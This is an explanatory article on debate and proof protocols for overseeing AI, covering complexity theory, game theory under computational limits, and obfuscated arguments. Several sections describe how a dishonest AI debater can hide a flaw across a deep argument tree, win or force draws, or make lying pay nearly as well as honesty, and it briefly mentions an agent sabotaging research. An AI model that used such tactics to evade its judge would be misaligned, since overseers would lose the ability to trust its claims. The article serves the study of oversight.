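# Oversight games between computationally bounded players: what debate and proof protocols guarantee when compute, capacity and data are limited

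## The games, the players and the limits on them

In an oversight game, AI players send messages to a weaker judge, whose verdict sets their rewards. AI safety researchers study these games because people want to train and check AI systems on work that no person can evaluate unaided, such as a very long proof or a large piece of software. If the rules make honesty the winning strategy, a player that learns to win also learns to be honest. The best-known oversight game is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human, who picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it as a training method in *AI safety via debate*. Related games come from the theory of interactive proofs, where a prover must convince a verifier that does not trust it. The first guarantees for debate assumed players with unlimited computing power. Real AI systems have limits, and much of the later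 theory examines which guarantees still hold under them.

### A debate about a code change

Suppose an AI agent at a software company submits a 4,000-line change to the code that decides who may open which file. The agent, Alice, claims that the change never lets one customer read another's files. The human reviewer has only an hour, too little to read it all, so the company rewards a second AI, Bob, for finding a flaw in the claim. Bob points to a function that opens a file without checking its owner. Alice replies that every caller of that function makes the check first. Bob names a caller that does not. The reviewer now has to read perhaps a dozen lines, and whichever AI is right about those lines wins.

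The exchange followed a single path through a large tree of possible objections and replies, but it is still evidence about the whole tree because each side had a reason to steer towards the other's weakest point. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they treat whether this is true in any particular setting as an empirical question. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) examines a similar setting, in which an AI research agent inside an AI company might sabotage its own results.

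### The formal model

In the formal version, the code and the claim become a string of bits *x* and a question with a yes-or-no answer. The inputs whose correct answer is yes form a set *L*, which complexity theorists call a language. Alice argues that *x* belongs to *L*, and Bob argues that it does not. They exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds, and then the judge (the "verifier" in work on proof systems) outputs 1 for Alice or 0 for Bob.

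The judge must run in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length *n*. It can compare every pair of entries in a list, which takes about *n*² steps, but it cannot try all 2ⁿ settings of *n* switches.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models human judgment as an oracle, a black box that takes a small question as a short string and returns yes or no in one step. In a second version the answers are random, which is closer to how human raters behave. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the same model, gives the example of reviewing the evidence on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions exclude studies with clear methodological flaws, and the oracle decides for each study whether a flaw is clear. The players can also query the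 oracle, but their queries represent predictions of what a person would say, so only the judge's queries take up human time.

When people are treated as a black box, their judgments act as an oracle that the computation can consult. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the most famous theorems about a verifier checking a single powerful prover can fail when the oracle is arbitrary. Competition between two provers avoids this problem, which is one reason to prefer debate to a single prover's proof when human judgment is the standard of correctness.

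Two probabilities, *c* and *s*, describe how well a protocol works. Completeness means that when the answer is yes, honest Alice wins the verdict 1 with probability at least *c*, whatever Bob does. Soundness means that when the answer is no, honest Bob keeps the probability of that verdict to at most *s*, whatever Alice does. The definition requires *c* above one half and *s* below it. A protocol with *c* = 2/3 and *s* = 1/3 may err a third of the time, but repeating it and taking the majority verdict reduces the error. A protocol without randomness has *c* = 1 and *s* = 0.

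Complexity classes describe how hard the question may be. The class P contains the questions that a polynomial-time algorithm can answer. NP contains those whose yes-answers have a short certificate that such an algorithm can check. For example, it is easy to check that a proposed school timetable has no clashes, even though finding such a timetable may be hard. PSPACE contains every question that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. One example is whether the first player can force a win in Go on an *n*-by-*n* board with a cap on the number of moves.

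Circuit size is the number of elementary logic gates in a fixed network that answers a question for inputs of one length. Checking that *n* bits are all 1 takes *n* − 1 two-input AND gates. Some questions need far more gates. Fortnow (2005), in *Beyond NP*, recounts Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer's theorem that a circuit needs more than 10¹²³ gates to decide which sentences of up to 616 symbols are true in a certain logical theory of the whole numbers. If each gate were the size of a proton, the circuit would fill the universe, based on Stockmeyer's estimate at the time of how large the universe is.

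Debate is a zero-sum game, meaning that what one player gains the other loses, as in Go. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In matching pennies, Alice and Bob each secretly choose heads or tails. Alice wins if the choices match, and Bob wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with even odds. All Nash equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the same expected payoff, called the value of the game.

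A dominant strategy is best whatever the opponent does. When the highest bidder in a sealed auction pays only the second-highest bid, bidding one's true valuation is dominant. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits first, anticipating that the other will respond as well as possible. An example is a two-turn debate from Irving and colleagues, in which Alice names a holiday destination, Bob may name a better one, and the judge can rank any two places. Alice expects Bob to exploit any better option, so she opens with the best place. These definitions ignore the computation needed to choose a move, and they need revision when players must take it into account.

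### Why alternating moves reach PSPACE

The central theorem of Irving and colleagues is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with which optimal debate gives the right answer in polynomially many turns.

Adding turns one at a time shows how the number of turns determines which problems the judge can decide. A judge *H* who answers the question *q* alone can decide problems in P. If Alice may send one message *x*, she wins when some message satisfies the judge, written ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*), and the corresponding class is NP. If Bob may reply with *y*, Alice needs a message that satisfies the judge whatever Bob replies, written ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*). Each further turn adds a quantifier, "there exists" for Alice and "for all" for Bob. When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class is PSPACE.

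A long computation illustrates the power of alternation. A machine with polynomial memory can run for exponentially many steps, yet its entire state at any moment fits into a short message. Suppose it runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Alice states the final result and the state at the halfway point. If the result is false, at least one half contains an error, and Bob picks a half that does. Alice then gives the state at the midpoint of that half, and they repeat this until, after 100 halvings, a single step remains for the judge to check. Conversely, a computer with polynomial memory can work out who wins any such debate by exploring the possible exchanges one at a time and storing only the current one. Debate before this kind of judge therefore decides exactly the problems in PSPACE.

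The mathematics is older than AI debate. In *Alternation* (1981), Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer studied machines with two kinds of branching. An existential branch accepts if at least one continuation accepts, and a universal branch accepts only if all of them do. They proved that the languages such machines accept in polynomial time are exactly those in PSPACE. Fortnow describes the same machines as a game in which two players take turns writing bits before a polynomial-time judge, and the machine accepts exactly when the first player has a winning strategy.

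### Where the theorem needs unlimited players

The word "optimal" implies unlimited computational power, because "there exists a message" can be true even if nobody could ever find the message. Irving and colleagues explicitly grant the models "arbitrary computational power" when they set up the theorem. They call the result an analogy, and they list unlimited agents and error-free judges among the simplifications that later theory should remove. The convention came from complexity theory. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, for example, defines a debate system as a contest between two computationally unbounded debaters, judged by a bounded verifier.

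Their example of counting primes shows how wide the gap can be. Alice claims to know how many primes lie below 2ⁿ, and also gives the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is false, so is the count for one of the halves. Bob picks that half, Alice splits it again, and after about *n* rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. Apart from that easy test, the judge only adds and subtracts. But honest Alice needs the true counts, and the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. Under the theorem, honesty wins this debate even though, for *n* = 200, Alice would need about 10³⁰ steps, or 40,000 years on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second.

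### What a weak judge costs by itself

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) use a model called feature debate to examine how much goes wrong when only the judge has limits. The world is a long list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and the correct answer to the question is the value of some function of them. Both debaters see the whole world. They state their answers simultaneously and then take turns revealing one feature each for *N* rounds, so the judge sees 2*N* features. Lying about a feature is pointless because the judge can check a single feature. The judge starts from correct prior probabilities and updates on each revealed feature, but ignores that the debaters chose what to reveal. A debater's payoff is the distance of the opponent's answer from the judge's final belief, minus the distance of the debater's own answer from it.

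Truth wins in this model if the answer depends on at most *N* features, because either debater can then reveal everything relevant without help from the other. With *N* + 1 relevant features, the guarantee can fail, and the error in the worst world can be the largest possible.

Suppose the code change is safe only if ten conditions hold. All ten do, but the judge starts out regarding each as an independent coin flip. The debate lasts five rounds. The debater arguing for safety reveals five conditions that hold, while the opponent spends five turns on irrelevant features. The other five conditions remain unseen, so the judge ends with a belief of (1/2)⁵, about 3 percent, that the change is safe. Both debaters can foresee this, so their best opening answer is 3 percent, although the correct answer is 100 percent. If the judge's prior makes each condition even less likely, the error approaches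 its maximum. On parity questions, debate fails on average as well as in the worst case. When the question is whether an odd number of *N* + 1 fair-coin features equal 1, the judge's belief stays at one half until the last feature is revealed.

The error bound is smaller when most features have little influence on the answer. Kovařík and Carey also analyse a version in which the debaters reveal features one binary digit at a time and the influence of the *i*-th feature shrinks like 2⁻ⁱ. The error after *N* rounds is then at most *L*/2^⌊√N⌋, where *L* bounds how much the answer can vary between worlds. After 25 rounds, the error is at most *L*/32.

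The collapse is due in good part to the model's rule that debaters may only reveal raw features. If Alice could instead assert that all ten conditions hold, and Bob had to name one that fails, the judge would only need to inspect that one condition. Kovařík and Carey themselves suggest that high-level claims that can be challenged in this way are critical to debate's success.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows how little of a debate the judge needs to read. For a question that a circuit of *s* gates can answer, Alice writes down the value of every gate and Bob points to one whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂ *s* bits, and then three gate values. For a circuit of about a million gates, the total is 23 bits. More generally, the paper proves that reading a number of bits proportional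 to log *n* suffices for every problem in PSPACE. The debaters are still assumed to be all-powerful. Good rules can thus largely make up for a judge's lack of time, provided that the judge's judgment is sound and the debaters can do whatever the rules require.

### Time, capacity and data

The difficulty now lies in that proviso. Buhl and colleagues require two things of a debate protocol. Players at equilibrium should be honest, and this should still hold for debaters with realistic computational limits, so that training can reach the equilibrium. They consider it unclear whether debate meets the second requirement. "Realistic limits" covers at least three different shortages, and Bob can face each of them separately while attacking the code change.

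Bob could run the new code on every possible request and look for a leak. The program for this search fits on a page, but it would take too many years to be useful, so here Bob lacks the time to compute a move. This can favour the liar, because planting a flaw may take far less work than finding it. In what researchers call an obfuscated argument, neither debater can feasibly locate the flaw.

Bob could also store an enormous table of known bugs and look up each line of the change. Each lookup is quick, but a neural network with a fixed number of weights may have no room for the table. This is a limit on the capacity to represent a strategy, and circuit size is a natural measure of that capacity. Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that if playing the debate takes a larger model than knowing the answer, systems trained by debate will be weaker than their rivals, and developers will have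 less reason to use them.

Now suppose that the reviewer rejects any code that calls a certain outdated library. If Bob knew this rule, he could exploit it with almost no time or memory. But he lacks the data to learn it, and the only source may be the reviewer's past verdicts. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that earlier theory assumed both players already know the judge's standard, and that a winning strategy may exist without anyone being able to find it. In their model, the debaters know only a class of possible judges and receive one verdict per debate. They also suspect that AI systems' advantage over people comes less from raw computation than from having learned facts about the world that people have not, which would make learning central to the problem.

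## What an equilibrium is when computing a move has a cost

Ordinary game theory treats a strategy as a list of what to do in every situation and ignores the computation needed to find the right entry. If a strategy is instead a program that the player has to run, two strategies that make the same moves can differ in value because one runs faster. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) builds this difference into the definition of a game.

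### Machine games

In a machine game, each player chooses a Turing machine, the standard formal model of a computer program. The machine takes the player's private information (the type) and random bits as input, and outputs an action. A complexity function assigns each pair of machine and input a number, which can stand for running time, memory or program length. Player *i*'s utility is *u*ᵢ(*t*, *a*, *c*), where *t* lists all players' types, *a* their actions and *c* the complexities of their machines. Nash equilibrium is defined as usual, with machines in place of strategies.

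One of their examples has a single player, who receives a random odd number between 2¹⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰¹ and may say whether it is prime. A correct answer earns 2, a wrong one loses 1,000, and declining to answer earns 1. The player also loses 2 if their machine runs for two or more units of time. Printing a fixed answer takes one unit, and testing whether a number of this size is prime always takes at least two.

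A player who runs the test earns 2 − 2 = 0. Always printing "composite" avoids the fee, but about one in 35 odd numbers of this size is prime, so the average payoff is roughly 2 × 34/35 − 1,000/35, or −27. Always printing "prime" is far worse. The best choice is to decline and earn 1, even though the player is able to run the test. If computation were free, the player should run the test however long the number is, and the same would be true here for any fee below 1.

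For any particular prime, however, the best machine prints "prime" immediately and earns 2. In an ordinary game, a strategy that is best on average is also best for every type that can occur. That fails here because no machine that uses little computation prints the right answer for all 2⁹⁹ numbers. The same can happen in debate, where a short winning reply may exist for every question even though no program within the compute limit finds them all. A trained debater is one program that faces many questions, so the analysis should count the computation the whole program needs across all of them.

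### Rock-paper-scissors without an equilibrium

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and the only equilibrium is for both players to choose uniformly at random. Halpern and Pass subtract 1 from a player's score for using a deterministic program and 2 for using one that randomises. If both players randomise, each averages −2. A player who switches to "always rock" still averages 0 before the deduction, and so −1 after it. The opponent then does better with "always paper", to which the best reply is "always scissors", and the replies keep cycling, so this version of the game has no equilibrium.

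No other pair of programs is an equilibrium either. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed move does at least as well in the game as any random mixture and costs 1 less, so neither player can randomise in equilibrium. If neither randomises, one of them always has a better reply.

Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in every game with finitely many players and actions, provided that players may randomise. The proof relies on the fact that any mixture of best responses is also a best response, because a mixture earns the average of what its parts earn. The set of best responses therefore has no gaps, and a fixed-point theorem gives a combination of strategies in which every player is responding optimally. If randomising has a cost, a mixture can earn less than each of its parts, so the set can have gaps. For example, against a uniformly random opponent, rock, paper and scissors each earn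 −1, but any mixture of them earns −2.

Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium exists if randomising is free, the players choose among finitely many deterministic machines and mixtures of them, there are finitely many types, and a machine can compute the game's probabilities and payoffs. Part of the proof shows that a machine can make the required random choices. This needs proof because a program limited to *T* fair coin tosses can only produce probabilities of the form *m*/2ᵀ, so it can never choose rock with probability exactly 1/3. With 10,000 tosses the error is negligible, and an approximate equilibrium is good enough for most purposes. Language models already sample their outputs at random, so randomising is probably less of an obstacle for debate than the computation needed to work out good arguments.

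### What a price does to threats

Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had earlier penalized complexity. His players use finite automata, machines with a fixed list of internal states. Each state prescribes a move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is better for each player whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. When the game repeats forever, standard game theory allows cooperation, because each player can threaten to punish a defector.

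Rubinstein's players care first about their average payoff, and among machines with equal payoffs they prefer the one with fewer states. If both players always cooperate, neither machine ever enters its punishment state, so each player prefers a machine without it. Without the threat of punishment, each player would gain by defecting, so constant cooperation cannot be an equilibrium.

A penalty on computation can also support cooperation if it falls on a different part of the strategy. Halpern and Pass consider a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. The best reply to a player who copies their opponent's previous move is to do the same until the last round and then defect, which requires counting the rounds. If the game lasts 50 rounds and each round's payoff counts for 90 percent as much as the previous one's, the final defection gains about 0.01. If using the memory needed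 to count rounds reduces a player's payoff by slightly more than that, it is an equilibrium for both players to copy each other throughout, and so to cooperate.

In debate, Bob's ability to find flaws plays the same role as punishment in Rubinstein's model. If Alice is always honest, Bob never needs this ability, and even a small penalty for keeping it gives him a reason to drop it.

### Hard limits on the strategies allowed

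A cap lets players use any program up to a threshold without penalty and rules out all others. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* surveys repeated games between automata with a maximum number of states. A best response is the best permitted automaton, even if a slightly larger one would do much better. There are finitely many permitted automata, and players can randomise among them without penalty, so an equilibrium exists by Nash's theorem.

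The cap can still change what happens in equilibrium. When the prisoner's dilemma lasts a known number of rounds *T*, unlimited players defect throughout, because they defect in the last round, and therefore in the one before it, and so on. *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) introduced the idea that limits on complexity can prevent this. In Neyman's precise version, for any whole number *k* and all sufficiently long games, caps between *T*^(1/*k*) and *T*^*k* states allow an equilibrium whose payoff is within 1/*k* of the payoff from full cooperation. In this equilibrium, players have to remember a stretch of random moves, which uses up states they could otherwise use to count the rounds. Once the caps exceed a certain exponential function of *T*, the equilibrium payoffs are again those of unlimited players.

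Neyman also presents Ben-Porath's theorems on zero-sum games, which are closer to debate. Suppose Alice and Bob play matching pennies forever, and Alice's automaton has *n* states. As long as the number of Bob's states grows more slowly than any exponential function of *n*, Alice can come close to breaking even by repeating a randomly chosen cycle of moves. With somewhat more than 2ⁿ states, Bob can keep guessing her pattern until he finds it, then win almost every round after that. Alice is safe against a moderately larger opponent because she is free to pick any cycle. The truth fixes which side an honest debater must defend, so Alice's safety does not carry over directly to debate.

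If randomising takes computation steps, a cap on steps can also leave a game with no equilibrium. In *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players*, Halpern, Pass and Reichman (2015) give each player a fixed number of steps to play a round of matching pennies and then compete to print the most characters in the steps that remain. With ten steps, a player who makes a fixed choice can print nine extra characters, but one who first draws a random bit can print at most eight. No equilibrium exists, because matching pennies has an equilibrium only if the players randomise, and a player who randomises could print more characters by making a fixed choice instead.

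### Polynomial-time players

Cryptographers usually limit players to polynomial time. Since polynomial time describes how running time grows with input size, they study a sequence of ever larger games, for example with longer secret keys. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2015) starts from a game in which Alice seals one of two options in an envelope and Bob guesses which. Alice then opens the envelope and wins if the guess is wrong. Players without envelopes can use a commitment scheme, an encrypted message that fixes Alice's choice without revealing it to anyone limited to polynomial time. If Bob had unlimited computing power, he could decode the message and win every time.

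A polynomial-time Bob has no exact best response, because a slightly longer program always wins slightly more often. If the key has 100 bits, a million random guesses succeed with probability below 10⁻²⁴, and two million guesses do about twice as well. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (2010) therefore uses computational Nash equilibrium, in which no polynomial-time deviation improves a player's utility by more than a negligible amount, meaning one that eventually shrinks faster than 1/*n*ᵏ for every fixed *k*. Halpern, Pass and Seeman prove that if a sequence of games faithfully represents an underlying game, each Nash equilibrium of that game has a computational counterpart in the sequence.

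A definition of equilibrium that ignores negligible gains can fail when a strategy has a tiny chance of winning an enormous prize. *Pseudo-Equilibria* (Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues, 2025) suggests comparing two strategies by their average payoffs over a limited number of sample plays, in which an event with a chance of 10⁻²⁴ will almost certainly not occur. Rewards in debate usually lie in a fixed range, so the simpler definition that ignores negligible gains is normally enough.

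Some games have no equilibrium even if negligible gains are ignored. Halpern, Pass and Reichman give two players a list of puzzles and reward whoever solves more. The puzzles use one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, and solving the *i*-th by brute force takes about *n*ⁱ steps. A player who runs for *n*⁵ steps loses to one who runs long enough to solve a few more puzzles, who in turn loses to one who runs even longer. Every player must run in polynomial time, but there is no largest polynomial, so a player can always do better by running longer. Players with unlimited compute do have an equilibrium, in which both solve every puzzle.

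### Efficiency relative to the opponent

Work on debate increasingly measures one player's computation relative to the other's. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines a set of strategies for Alice, such as all language models of a given architecture and size. Bob may use any circuit up to a certain size whose gates can each call one of Alice's strategies. Bob's compute limit is a multiple of Alice's, so it grows if her models take more compute to run.

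A Stackelberg equilibrium always exists here, because both strategy sets are finite and Alice commits first. The order matters because Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct Bob's strategy by running Alice's many times, which is possible only once hers is fixed. If Alice could then switch to a strategy that runs Bob's many times, and Bob could do the same in response, their budgets would keep growing, as they do in the puzzle contest.

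A best response now means the best program that uses at most a stated multiple of the opponent's computation. This definition suits AI training, where developers can give one model several times the computation of another but not 2ⁿ times as much. It does not specify how much computation the players use in absolute terms.

### What happens to honest debate

Under a cap in the prime-counting debate, Alice can't run any program that carries out her honest strategy. The capped game still has an equilibrium among the remaining strategies, but it may not be honest. A relative bound is a stricter test of the protocol, because it requires that honesty can win with a modest multiple of the liar's effort.

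When computing a move reduces a player's payoff, Alice and Bob may choose not to play honestly even if they can. Suppose the winner of the code-review debate receives 1 and the loser −1. The extra computation needed to write a correct change rather than a flawed one reduces Alice's payoff by 0.1. Searching for a flaw reduces Bob's payoff by 0.2, and he wins only if he searches and the change is flawed.

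If Bob always searched, Alice would write correct code, and he would then do better not to search. But if he never searched, she would always submit flawed code, so in equilibrium both randomise. Searching raises Bob's reward by 2 when there is a flaw, so he is indifferent to searching when the flaw rate is 0.2/2, or 10 percent. By the same reasoning, he searches 0.1/2, or 5 percent, of the time. Both could play honestly every time, but one change in ten is flawed and Bob misses most of the flaws. Both players can also gain by computing less, so the game is no longer zero-sum and its equilibria are no longer guaranteed to have the same payoffs.

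### Does training charge for computation?

In the debate games of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the judge's procedure determines the payoffs from the messages alone. Limits on computation restrict which strategies a player can use, but using more computation within those limits does not reduce the player's reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning on a language model is similar if the reward depends only on the final answer. The network's size and maximum output length cap the model's computation, and additional reasoning within those caps does not reduce its reward, although the developer pays for it. The developer also pays for training, which is the search for a good strategy. Halpern and Pass likewise do not reduce a player's utility for the computation needed to work out which machine is best.

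A length penalty changes this by subtracting a small amount of reward for every token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes. At 0.01 per thousand tokens, a search that takes 20,000 tokens reduces Bob's reward by 0.2, the same amount as in the code-review example. A fixed budget of 10,000 tokens would instead make that search impossible. A budget of 30,000 would allow it but leave only 10,000 tokens for everything else, so even with a fixed budget, Bob has to weigh one line of attack against another when several need the same tokens.

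The effect of a computation cost also depends on which debater bears it. In the code-review example, raising Alice's cost of writing correct code makes Bob search more often but leaves the flaw rate at 10 percent, while doubling Bob's search cost doubles the flaw rate. If a developer wants shorter outputs, this model suggests penalizing length for the AI that makes the claim but not for its critic.

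## How a dishonest debater can make honest play intractable

In the code-review example, Bob could find any flaw if he searched long enough. A dishonest Alice can sometimes split her claim into parts so that no feasible search will find the flaw in her argument, even though both players know the flaw exists.

### Recursive debate

A recursive debate begins with a claim that is too large for the judge to check. Alice splits it into *q* subclaims and asserts that each is true and that together they establish the original claim. Bob picks a subclaim that he considers false, and Alice splits that one in the same way. After *d* rounds, the judge decides the small claim that remains. Alice wins if it is true, and otherwise Bob wins.

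With *q* subclaims per round and *d* rounds, the full tree of subclaims has *q*ᵈ leaves, but the debaters write only *q* × *d* subclaims. With ten subclaims per round and six rounds, they write 60 instead of a million. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this saving matters. An AI system may have learned shortcuts that let it answer a question in, say, a thousand steps, each of which would take another thousand steps to justify to a person. In a two-round debate, Alice writes her thousand steps, Bob challenges one, and she expands only that one. They write 2,000 steps instead of the million in the complete human-checkable argument.

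The saving depends on Bob identifying which of Alice's subclaims is false. A player with unlimited computing power can always do this, but a bounded player needs a feasible method.

### Debates between people

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people played the debaters. Two players who knew physics debated a problem before a judge who knew little, one arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. Early judges were often inattentive, so the researchers began admitting only people who answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The physics requirement was meant to ensure that the debates would still be hard for them to judge.

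The researchers looked for tactics that let a dishonest player win, and changed the rules to block them. Barnes described one such tactic in a podcast interview (Filan, 2021). In a debate about how the water level changes as floating icebergs melt, when some of them contain more than ice, a dishonest debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one part of the argument and the ice plus an air bubble in another. The remedy was cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a saved copy of the debater that does not know how the debate continued. Another new rule deducted a little of a player's score for choosing which point to pursue. Only a player who knew where the mistake was could recover the deduction, by exposing the mistake.

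That last rule assumes that an honest player knows where the mistake is. But dishonest players could write arguments whose mistake neither side could locate, and Barnes and Christiano believed this was possible for every physics question they studied. At the early branches of these arguments, nobody could tell which half contained the error, and the easiest way to find it seemed to be reading every step. Irving and others had suggested years before that this could happen in theory. The new observation was that people could often do it in ordinary language, with arguments that looked much like honest ones.

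A dishonest debater can pick a relevant subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater then argues for the subclaim and for the step from it to the answer. After many repetitions, the argument contains false assumptions that even the debater cannot identify.

Formal logic gives an exact version. To defend a false statement *F*, Alice picks a statement *A* that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these is false (the first if *A* is false, the second if *A* is true), and she does not need to know which. She can split both assertions the same way with new statements, so that exactly one of four is false, then one of eight. After 20 rounds, one assertion in about a million is false.

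Kovařík and Carey earlier described a related tactic, stalling, in which each misleading argument takes the honest player several rounds to rebut. The honest player knows these rebuttals and lacks only the time to give them, whereas it has no rebuttal to an obfuscated argument.

Honest arguments were also long, and a single error could undermine them. One argument already had about 30 claims when less than half of its tree was written out. The judge often needed to be at least 99 percent confident about a leaf to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too demanding.

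They concluded that people can trust an argument only if random challenges would probably expose a flaw in it. This holds when the argument is small, or when it stays correct unless many of its steps are wrong. Debate between polynomial-time players then reaches only the complexity class MA, rather than PSPACE as in the earlier theorem. MA contains the questions whose yes-answers have a polynomial-length proof that a randomised polynomial-time checker can verify.

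This evidence is informal. Barnes told Filan that the team "haven't robustly experimentally shown" that the tactic works. They wrote some of these arguments and judged for themselves that the flaws were hard to find, but had not systematically asked other experts to look for them.

### A number that is easy to test and hard to factor

The standard example of an obfuscated argument uses a number *x* that is the product of two secret primes, each about 308 digits long. The question is whether *x* is prime, and Alice falsely answers yes.

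Bob can easily find out that she is wrong. If *x* is prime and *a* is any whole number from 1 to *x* − 1, then dividing *a*^(*x*−1) by *x* leaves a remainder of 1. For *x* = 91 and *a* = 2, the remainder is 64, so 91 is composite, but the calculation does not reveal its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test refines this idea to catch composite numbers that it would otherwise miss. A laptop can run the test on a 617-digit number in well under a second.

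A composite number must have a factor between 2 and its square root, so Alice divides this range for *x* into ten intervals and claims that none contains a factor. Nine of the ten claims are true, because only the smaller of *x*'s two prime factors lies in the range. Bob picks an interval, Alice divides it into ten again, and they continue until a single number remains, which the judge checks by division. For 91, the range runs from 2 to 9, and Bob can try every number. For the 617-digit *x*, the range contains about 10³⁰⁸ numbers, and the debate lasts about 308 rounds.

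Alice only has to name the ends of the intervals, which she can choose so that each seems equally likely to contain the factor, but Bob has to know which interval contains it. If he always chose correctly, his choices would lead him to the prime itself, so honest play in this debate is at least as hard as factoring *x*.

As of December 5, 2026, nobody has published a fast factoring algorithm for non-quantum computers. In November, rumours spread that an AI company had found one, which would threaten the widely used RSA encryption system. America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026) found no published algorithm. It quotes Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist whose blog had helped spread the rumours, as saying that the result he knew about "will not lead to imminent danger for any currently deployed cryptosystems". According to BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA*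 (2026), AI-generated papers from Google that may have fed the rumours analyse the running time of an existing method without speeding it up.

Factoring is also still slow in practice. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that Stephen Weis used Claude to adapt existing software and factored a 270-digit number in September. The factoring took ten days and about 30 years of GPU time. A fast factoring algorithm would remove this example of obfuscation, but the recipe from formal logic does not depend on factoring.

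Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate, because Bob can present a proof that the primality test is correct. Alice can reply that the proof contains an error she cannot locate, but the proof is short enough for the judge to see that an error would be much easier to find than a factor. They were more worried about the physics debates, where the honest arguments were also long and the honest player could not show that a mistake in them would be easy to find.

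### One chance in a million

Suppose exactly one leaf of Alice's argument is false, and Bob doesn't know where it is. In each round he picks the right one of *q* subclaims with probability 1/*q*, so after *d* rounds he finds the flaw with probability *q*⁻ᵈ. With ten subclaims per round and six rounds, that is one in a million.

If the winner receives 1 and the loser −1, an honest Alice, whose leaves are all true, always earns 1, while a lying Alice earns 0.999998 on average. The reward gap, the difference in expected reward between honest and dishonest play, is two millionths. In a training run with 100,000 such lies, there is a 90 percent chance that Bob never catches one, in which case lying earns as much as honesty. Bob loses almost every time he correctly objects, whichever subclaim he picks, so he learns nothing from his rewards about where to look and may learn to stop objecting.

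Small imperfections in training outweigh such a gap. If the judge decides 1 percent of the final claims wrongly, detecting the gap from the rewards would take on the order of ten billion debates. With the length penalty of 0.01 per thousand tokens from the earlier example, the penalty for a single token is five times the gap, so Alice gets a higher expected reward by lying whenever the lie shortens her argument by even one token.

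The judge could instead declare a draw when Bob insists there is a flaw but cannot find it. Buhl and colleagues say a dishonest debater can use obfuscated arguments to force a draw. Barnes told Filan that a forced draw is as worrying as a dishonest win, because debates that keep ending in draws are useless for training. If the judge believed Bob, a dishonest Bob could defeat any long and correct argument by claiming it had a flaw somewhere.

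Checking one random leaf hardly helps the judge, because the leaf will be true every time in an honest argument and 999,999 times in a million in the obfuscated one. Checking all million leaves would show which kind of argument it is, but Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone with enough compute to do this doesn't need a recursive debate. They can have the debaters write out their complete arguments and run a checker over them.

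If Alice's argument were instead robust, meaning that her conclusion could be false only when at least a tenth of the leaves were false, a random challenge would expose a lie at least 10 percent of the time. The reward gap would then be at least 0.2, which would be easy to detect during training.

### How serious is the problem?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the 2020 experiments, and infer that debaters are likely to end up using it in some settings. A few physics problems, with players who were deliberately looking for ways to win, are weak evidence for that. Barnes has become less sure that the tactic is general. Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), she said that her recipe plausibly fails for many claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured. She also thought that the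 honest players might have done better with more stable arguments that drew on independent lines of evidence.

A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggested that a liar may find it hard to spread an error over many leaves without soon contradicting themselves. Someone replied that mild cases are common. For example, when Alice is asked for the best option of some kind, she may offer the best she has found while knowing that more work could turn up a better one. In most such cases, Bob can win if he has more resources. Factoring is unusual because the gap between finding nothing and finding a factor is so wide.

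Later experiments have not settled how common the problem is. Irving, replying to Barnes, said the experiments had been too underpowered to detect it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that early experiments focused on reading-comprehension questions, with a judge who could see only short verified quotes from the text. One quote can often settle such a question, which leaves little room for a deep and misleading argument. Barnes would prefer experiments that use well-trained judges and test whether debate gives the right answer very reliably, rather than whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

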